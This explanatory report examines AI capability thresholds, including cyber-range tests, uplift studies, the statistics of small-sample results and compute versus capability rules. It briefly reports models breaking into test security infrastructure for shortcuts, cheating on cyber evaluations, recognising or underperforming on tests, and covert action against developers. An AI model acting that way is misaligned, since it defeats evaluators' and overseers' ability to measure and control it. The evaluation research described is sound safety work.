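# Measurable capability thresholds in AI governance and the publication of dangerous-capability tests

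## What a capability measure is and how policy came to use one

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI model takes on new duties, such as stronger safeguards or outside review. These thresholds apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. Thresholds depend on capability evaluation, the process of measuring what a model can do, from choosing tasks and tools to scoring and interpreting the results. AI companies began setting thresholds for themselves in 2023, and governments have since started to put them into law.

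OpenAI applied its own rule on 5 February 2026, when it released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Before the release, it tested the model's ability to carry out attacks on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. In one scenario, the model had to detect that an internal server was running an altered program, find a copy of that program, work out how it functioned, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8 of the 15 scenarios (53%), and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%).

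With that score and its results on two other cyber tests, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all the cutoffs that OpenAI treats as warning signs of "High" cyber capability. High means, roughly, that a model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule this out, and it changed the release as a precaution. Paying users got the model for everyday programming, but Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company held back full access through its API, which lets other software call a model automatically and at scale. OpenAI also reserved the more sensitive security uses for vetted professionals.

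The same rule had larger effects six months later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High, in an unreleased model named Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

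### Capability, propensity and risk

In these rules, a model's capability is what it can do when well prompted and equipped, whether or not it usually does it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). Testers can observe only performance. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the prompt was poor, that a tool was missing or that the model stopped too early.

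Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or a larger computing budget. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, it allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and when the model stopped to ask for a hint, Irregular told it to carry on. The computing budget alone can change a score substantially. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes running the Anthropic model on a simulated corporate network with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model was still making progress when the budget ran out. Such a score is best read as the minimum the model can do, provided its successes were genuine.

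Propensity is what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capability they take a standard formula from the theory of examinations:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success climbs as θ passes b. The chance is one half when θ = b, and more capability never lowers it. A propensity, by contrast, can be too strong as well as too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, but a timid model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The paper therefore models success as the product of two curves, one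 rising at the lower edge of an acceptable band and the other falling at the upper edge. In tests on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The propensities tested were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show that anyone can yet measure a model's willingness to attack a power grid.

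A safety test can give the wrong result if it confuses a model's unwillingness to answer with inability. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that declines to answer questions about pathogens looks like one that does not know the answers. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a deliberately safe partial answer 30% of the time. To avoid underestimating a model's capability, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

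Capability can also rise while the propensity to misbehave falls. Astra was a much stronger hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard exploitation tasks in a simulated environment where they could take a shortcut by breaking into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognise that they are being tested.

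Risk depends on what a model can do and what it tends to do, and also on things outside the model: who can reach it, what they want from it, and which safeguards are in place. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, calls for tests of propensity as well as capability, and treats propensity tests as necessary for judging how likely harm is. Two OpenAI products show how far risk can vary under the same capability rating. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol with extra training to find flaws and refuse less. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of risky cyber requests, while Sol with its standard safeguards completes 1.5%. OpenAI rates both High, but it offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to vetted security specialists, who must prove their identity and accept monitoring. A capability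 threshold does not measure these differences, so a rule based only on the rating would treat the two products alike.

### Which capabilities, and which tests

Company policies largely agree on what to fear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found three dangers that recur most often:

- help with biological weapons, which many policies widen to include chemical, radiological and nuclear ones;
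- cyberattack, either by making human attackers more effective or by automating their work;
- automated AI research, where a model does the work of expert researchers and so speeds up the arrival of still more capable models.

Some policies also cover other capabilities, including large-scale manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself across servers and fund its own operation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

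Two of the three main ways to test for these capabilities are benchmarks and expert red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The cyber range above is an elaborate example. A simpler one has 108 questions, and for each, OpenAI plants an error in a published laboratory protocol, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities and follow up on whatever they find. This takes longer, and the results depend more on who does the testing.

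An uplift study tests people to measure how much a model improves their chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers usually compare separate groups, because a person who has tried the task once is no longer new to it. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with ordinary resources, and 20 of another 50 complete it with a model's help. The uplift is then 20 percentage points. The result depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. If the baseline were always the previous year's model, many small increases could add up to a large danger without any single study showing much uplift.

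*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rates red-teaming and uplift studies as stronger evidence of real-world risk than automated tests, but as needing more time and expertise. Developers therefore tend to start with benchmarks and use the more demanding methods on models that come close to a capability threshold.

### Precision, objectivity and validity

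A measure is precise if its error is small and its rule is unambiguous. OpenAI's range has a clear rule, but its error depends on the model's success rate. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt at a scenario will pass at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time, so a repeat of the test will nearly always give the same result. At a 5% chance per attempt, the figure falls to 56%, and a repeat will give the same result only about half the time. The British range, which has 32 steps, lacks a clear rule. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same range by nine milestones. A threshold of "able to complete the range" would not specify whether 3 in 10 is enough.

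A measure is objective if independent testers following the same protocol reach the same answer. Many cyber tests hide a "flag", a string of characters that the model can obtain only by breaking in, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A score means little without its protocol, however. On the eleven range scenarios that OpenAI ran on both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven. On Irregular's network-attack challenges, the older model did better, scoring 100% to the newer model's 86%. Irregular used different tasks and ran the two models in different software, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either test lacks objectivity.

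Validity is the degree to which a test score tracks the real-world ability it is meant to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that asks a model to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, so its ability was real, though the perfect score was a poor measure of it.

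A measure can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. For example, a company's staff might mark thousands of answers against a fixed scheme and get nearly the same average on every run. That measure is precise, but it lacks the other two properties if an outside panel using the same scheme gives consistently lower marks and the model had memorised the questions. A hidden-flag test with three attempts and a solution that has leaked onto the internet is only objective. Any two laboratories will agree on what counts as a success, but one success in three attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%.

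The best evidence on Astra comes close to having validity alone. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some production defences, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It also broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It is hard to think of a test closer to a real attack. But two targets give no error estimate, and the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without specifying how many or how hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers other targets, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

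### From compute thresholds to capability thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set the first legal thresholds for frontier models. These were compute thresholds, which treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its capability. Company policies tied to capability itself began in 2023, when METR proposed the idea. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

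Legislators and regulators took up the approach in 2025 in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management in the field as voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs the director of the National Security Agency to set a threshold of cyber capability through a classified testing process.

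## Why policy decisions need a measured threshold

A capability threshold settles in advance part of the decision about whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, which a company could otherwise make model by model. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to define the first policies based on such thresholds, argued for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or even development until it does.

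Karnofsky's main example is the capability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, around $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause when tests show that the model is approaching the capability.

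### Agreeing on a response before the danger arrives

In 2024, people disagreed sharply about whether dangerous models were imminent, but they did not need to settle that question to support an if-then commitment. Those who expect a dangerous model soon can expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who expect one in decades, or never, can expect it to require little more than regular testing. A duty on every developer to adopt the full safeguards at once would lack this broad appeal, because it would burden developers whose models pose no such danger. The burden would also be heavy. Karnofsky noted that nobody yet knew how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything.

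The bargain needs a measurable threshold because both camps must later accept the same evidence that a model has crossed it. A promise to act "if a model becomes dangerous" would only postpone their argument until the model is finished, when the developer has most to lose by stopping. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then analyses the risk and judges the result against those criteria.

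The LessWrong forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates what can happen when nobody writes the criteria down. It imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause AI development if a model shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should honour the promise they would have made and pause now. This is a fair warning that people's sense of what is alarming can drift as models improve. But the imagined trigger is so loose that a single odd answer in a laboratory test might meet it, and a developer in 2020 could have signed the commitment without agreeing to anything definite.

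A definite threshold also helps people plan. A company that expects its models to reach the threshold in two years knows what security it must build by then, and Anthropic has described increasing its hiring for security and red-teaming for this reason. Testers know what they have to measure. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that could deserve this kind of advance commitment.

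### Checking promises, comparing companies and pausing together

If a company promises only to release its models responsibly, outsiders cannot check whether it has kept that promise. If it instead names a test, a score and the safeguards that follow, an outsider with access to the model can run the test and check whether the safeguards are in place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, warns that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. It cites earlier AI policy in New York, where self-assessment led to widespread "null compliance", meaning that there was little sign that anyone was complying and no easy way to tell who had to.

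Comparing companies takes more than a threshold at each one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that company thresholds differ so much, and depend so often on private tests, that a developer can justify a fast release while claiming to be as careful as its competitors. Developers with stricter rules then come under pressure to loosen them. The paper proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with any company free to set a stricter one.

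A shared threshold would also make it easier for companies to pause together. A developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and the danger remains if they continue. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies it compared, but each company sets its own threshold. They would therefore stop at different times, and each could cite a rival that was still training as a reason to continue. With a shared threshold, they would all know which test result requires a pause and which safeguards would end it.

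Companies also need to trust that their rivals will stop. Karnofsky accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful developer is close to building a more capable model. This clause depends on measurement as much as the commitment does, because without an agreed way to compare the two developers' models, a company could invoke it on little more than suspicion.

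Coordinated slowing of AI development became a practical question in 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A number of researchers and industry leaders were calling for the whole field to slow down. But Cotra thinks people are discussing how to verify such commitments before the science can support it. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could check. A shared threshold is therefore more realistic for cyberattacks, where testers can at least see whether a model broke in, than for loss of control.

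### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. They describe useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Regulators care about the harm a model might do, but nobody can measure that before it happens, so they have to measure something else in its place.

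Risk is continuous, so a model just below any threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. Any decision about duties has this problem, because a company either submits a model to outside review or doesn't. Someone deciding case by case also draws a line, but others can't see it. Other fields use fixed thresholds despite this problem. American law puts banks with at least $250 billion in assets under heightened supervision, and it limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.

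Rule-makers can add levels so that duties increase in smaller steps, as OpenAI does with High and Critical. They can also set the threshold below the capability they fear, so that a small error doesn't let a dangerous model through. Companies would still have an incentive to stay just under a threshold.

The first laws used training compute as a stand-in for capability, for good reasons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone may have stolen the model or used it to do serious harm. Developers can estimate compute before training, and a high threshold affects only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs.

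| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The number of operations in training, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act or 10^26 in the 2023 US order | Performance on tests of a dangerous ability |
| When the answer is known | Before training, as an estimate | After training, or partly during it |
| Cost of measuring | Low, since developers budget for compute anyway | Low for simple benchmarks, high for realistic tests with experts |
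| Who can check it | Whoever runs or monitors the data centre | Outside testers with sufficient access to the model |
| How it fails | Misses small but capable models and catches large but harmless ones | Misses abilities that testers fail to draw out, and can mistake memorised answers for ability |

Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, as it did when OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2. Several developments have since weakened the link between training compute and capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, transfers ability with little compute. Developers also use more compute when a model is in use, which a training threshold does not count. On the British cyber range, for example, a tenfold increase in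 compute per attempt improved performance by up to 59% with no change in the models' training compute, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on training compute alone, and that it works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They find capability tests promising because such tests come closer to measuring the danger a rule is meant to address, but they do not settle which tests are reliable. Regulators can use both measures. With a compute threshold, a developer can know before training that it must secure its systems and test the resulting model. The test results can then determine which further safeguards the model needs. Some duties must apply before those results are available, because a developer that first learns of a dangerous capability after training cannot go back and protect the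 model from theft during training.

### Two releases in April 2026

Two recent releases show the difference a capability threshold makes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Testers ran both on the British cyber range with the same computing budget. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation, the figure Anterola and colleagues use. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, and both averaged 22 steps. But no model had completed the range before 2026.

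OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High under its cyber threshold. OpenAI then added safeguards, offered a Trusted Access programme, and published its results against criteria it had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues judge that Anthropic's Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to act on that result.

Anthropic had no threshold, but it delayed Mythos rather than release a dangerous model without safeguards. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, included "delaying Mythos" in a list of safety measures that had cost the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures came at substantial cost but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The company that did have a threshold released its model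 under safeguards, so the comparison does not support the idea that a developer needs a threshold to be careful.

It does show how a threshold helps people outside the company. Anyone who had read OpenAI's policy could predict that a High rating would bring stronger safeguards, and could object if it didn't. Anthropic's policy gave outsiders no basis for a similar prediction about cyberattack, no standard for judging whether the delay was long enough, and no reason to expect another delay with the next model. Amodei gave his list in reply to a critic, one of whose complaints was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not show that risks were under control.

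Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the British range at a budget of 100 million tokens. This common rule would have covered both models and treated the two companies alike, but it would have applied later than OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February, and that model failed to complete the range in all ten attempts. Any shared threshold makes companies comparable, so agreement on one is not evidence that it is set at the right level.

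### Expert judgement and fixed rules

The Mythos delay is good evidence for people who trust expert judgement over fixed rules. Anthropic's staff knew the model and responded to a danger that no threshold in their policy covered. Fixed rules can only cover dangers that someone foresaw, and Karnofsky expects some of today's commitments to look ill-conceived in hindsight. The EU's AI Act keeps a compute threshold and adds judgement to it. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

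Replacing the rule is riskier, partly because the experts with the best information usually work for the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model was not capable enough. Outsiders therefore needed a measurement to confirm that the company's experts were right.

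Outside experts do not fully solve the problem either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen extensive private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, the public can choose to trust METR over Anthropic but cannot reproduce METR's reasoning. Cotra similarly argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they depend on opaque judgement.

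### Capability as the first part of a risk assessment

Another objection is that risk depends on who can reach the model as well as on what it can do. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate the effect of access by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the added damage under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. These estimates are guesses, as the paper makes clear, and they leave out the help the same model would give defenders.

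A threshold can identify which models need a full assessment without settling how a developer releases them. Capability is a sensible place to start because, if a model clearly cannot do a task, the developer doesn't need to estimate how many people would try it or how well the safeguards would stop them. Low capability is therefore good evidence of low risk. If the model can do the task, those questions become relevant, so high capability is a reason to look further but doesn't establish that the risk is high.

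### When safety depends on a model's limits

Developers rely on this reasoning when they argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses it to argue that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer without being noticed. Its later claims are about the models' inclinations and the safeguards around them.

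METR assessed that argument on 20 October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

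A safety claim of this kind depends heavily on the measure used to support it. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a model lacks the ability, but can say only that each of the other two steps has at most a 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. If a harder test of the same model lowers the reviewer's confidence in its inability to 80%, the limit rises to 5%, and most of the case for the model's safety is lost.

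Tests are already becoming less able to support such claims. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's August report covers, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had managed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities from these results, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic as well as on the tests. METR was testing research ability rather than skill at covert sabotage, but any test that a model nearly masters has the same limitation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving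 rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Critics of thresholds worry that a number can give false assurance. That risk depends on the test result. Most tests are easier than the real task, partly because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Karnofsky explains that a low score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model would fail at the real task, provided the testers made a serious effort to draw out its best performance. A high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the danger out. It is a mistake to conclude that the model is safe just because nobody has shown it completing the real task.

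OpenAI's rule for Astra avoided this mistake by applying the stricter duties once the company could not rule out Critical capability. But as models master the available tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger in a growing number of models, including some that are harmless. A threshold that catches nearly every new model exempts very few from the stricter duties, so it loses much of its appeal to people who doubted the danger in the first place. Keeping their support requires harder tests.

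## How a dangerous capability is measured, and how precise the result is

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, the cyber range that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, as a harder test than the hidden-flag exercises it had given models since 2023. Those exercises test specific skills in isolation, but real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines and can take a human expert weeks. The range measures whether models can carry out attacks of that kind. Its results now appear in company safety documents and in proposals for common thresholds, so their reliability matters.

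### From the task to the score

The range simulates a small company's network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the model starts with access to the network, as an attacker would after a first break-in. The attack then takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

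The model works alone, through software that passes its commands to the simulated machines and returns the output until the model finishes or uses up its budget, normally 100 million tokens. That is far more text than a model can process at once, so the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary the model writes. The model gets feedback on whether it has completed the task but, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, not on partial progress. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

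AISI usually makes ten attempts with each model and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the series, averaged 1.7 steps on a budget of 10 million tokens. The table shows later results at 100 million tokens. Its last column gives the range of true completion rates consistent with each result, at 95% confidence.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
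|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| Best US model by July 2026 (unnamed) | 28.5, averaged over the leading US models | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93% |

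OpenAI's documentation reports two completions for GPT-5.5, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports three. It attributes the better Mythos result to a newer version of the same model. A score therefore applies to a particular version and can go out of date even if no new product is released.

The average number of steps can obscure differences between attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Anterola and colleagues pair the newer version's six completions with the older version's average of 22. If six completions and an average of 22 came from the same ten attempts, the four failures would have averaged 7 steps, well short of where the weaker Opus 4.6 usually got.

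The newest results are from July 2026, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the model for anyone to download. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

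### What ten attempts can show

Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same true chance of success, p. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The exact interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out any value of p that makes the observed result too surprising. It excludes a low p if that value would produce at least this many successes less than 2.5% of the time, and a high p if that value would produce this few or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. For 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5 therefore fits a model that finishes the attack once in forty attempts, and also one that finishes more often than not.

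A run of failures also leaves the true success rate uncertain. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the upper end of the interval solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.31. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's completion rate as below 0.05, but a tester would need 72 failures in a row to support that figure at the same level of confidence.

There is even less evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex. Only five of its ten attempts in AISI's April results went beyond 10 million tokens, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million. The other five attempts had almost no chance of succeeding, so the result is better read as 0 successes in 5 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 52%.

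Small samples also make models harder to compare. GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten attempts and the newer Mythos Preview had six, but two equally capable models would show a gap at least that wide about one time in six. The difference between Opus 4.6, which had no completions in ten attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time.

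This matters most when a legal or company duty depends on the result. The common rule that Anterola and colleagues propose takes effect once the lower end of the interval for a model's completion rate rises above zero. In practice, a single success triggers the rule, even though they chose the interval to keep one noisy attempt from deciding the outcome. Any success puts the lower end above zero, because a model with no chance of finishing could never have succeeded. For Kimi K3's single completion, the lower end is 0.0025.

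The result depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and a 95% chance in sixty. A developer that hoped to stay below the threshold would have good reason to stop at ten. Anterola and colleagues insist that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, but they don't say what it should be.

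Kimi K3 averages 17 steps and Opus 4.6 averages 16, yet only Kimi K3 would cross the proposed threshold. If both models had a true completion rate of 10%, Opus 4.6 would still fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

More attempts would resolve much of this uncertainty. At $85 each, sixty attempts cost about $5,100, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof and require a developer to show that the true rate is below 5%, which would take the 72 straight failures and cost about $6,100.

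### What moves the score apart from the model

The computing budget alone can determine the result. With 10 million tokens per attempt, every model that AISI had tested by early July would probably have scored 0 of 10 on The Last Ones. The 59% gain that Anterola and colleagues cite comes from AISI's paper on the range, by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), which found no plateau in performance up to 100 million tokens.

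Later results show that some models' scores level off as token use increases. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a model as having levelled off if its score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the test. Three of five models were still improving faster than that at 100 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one.

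On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, a model's success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time its token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a policy set its threshold at 20%, whether that model crossed it would depend on the token budget used in the test.

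Testers therefore have to judge how much an attacker would spend. Irregular, which worked with AISI on these experiments, suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 an attempt and a success rate of 20%, a completed attack costs $425 on average. A low success rate therefore offers little protection if an attacker can try again, although a failed attempt on a well-defended network might expose the attacker.

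Test conditions also affect the result. In tests outside cybersecurity, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, this raised scores by 9 percentage points without feedback and by 25 when models learned whether each answer was right. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked. AISI and CAISI also tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so the results reflect more capability than the public can access.

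Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it, which would make the score too low. Cheating can make the score too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Cybench, a public set of hidden-flag exercises from 2024, is saturated, with a top score of about 93%. Under the first section's formula for the chance of success, with a = 1, one extra unit of capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but from 93% to only 97%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has passed an easy level, but not that it remains below a hard one.

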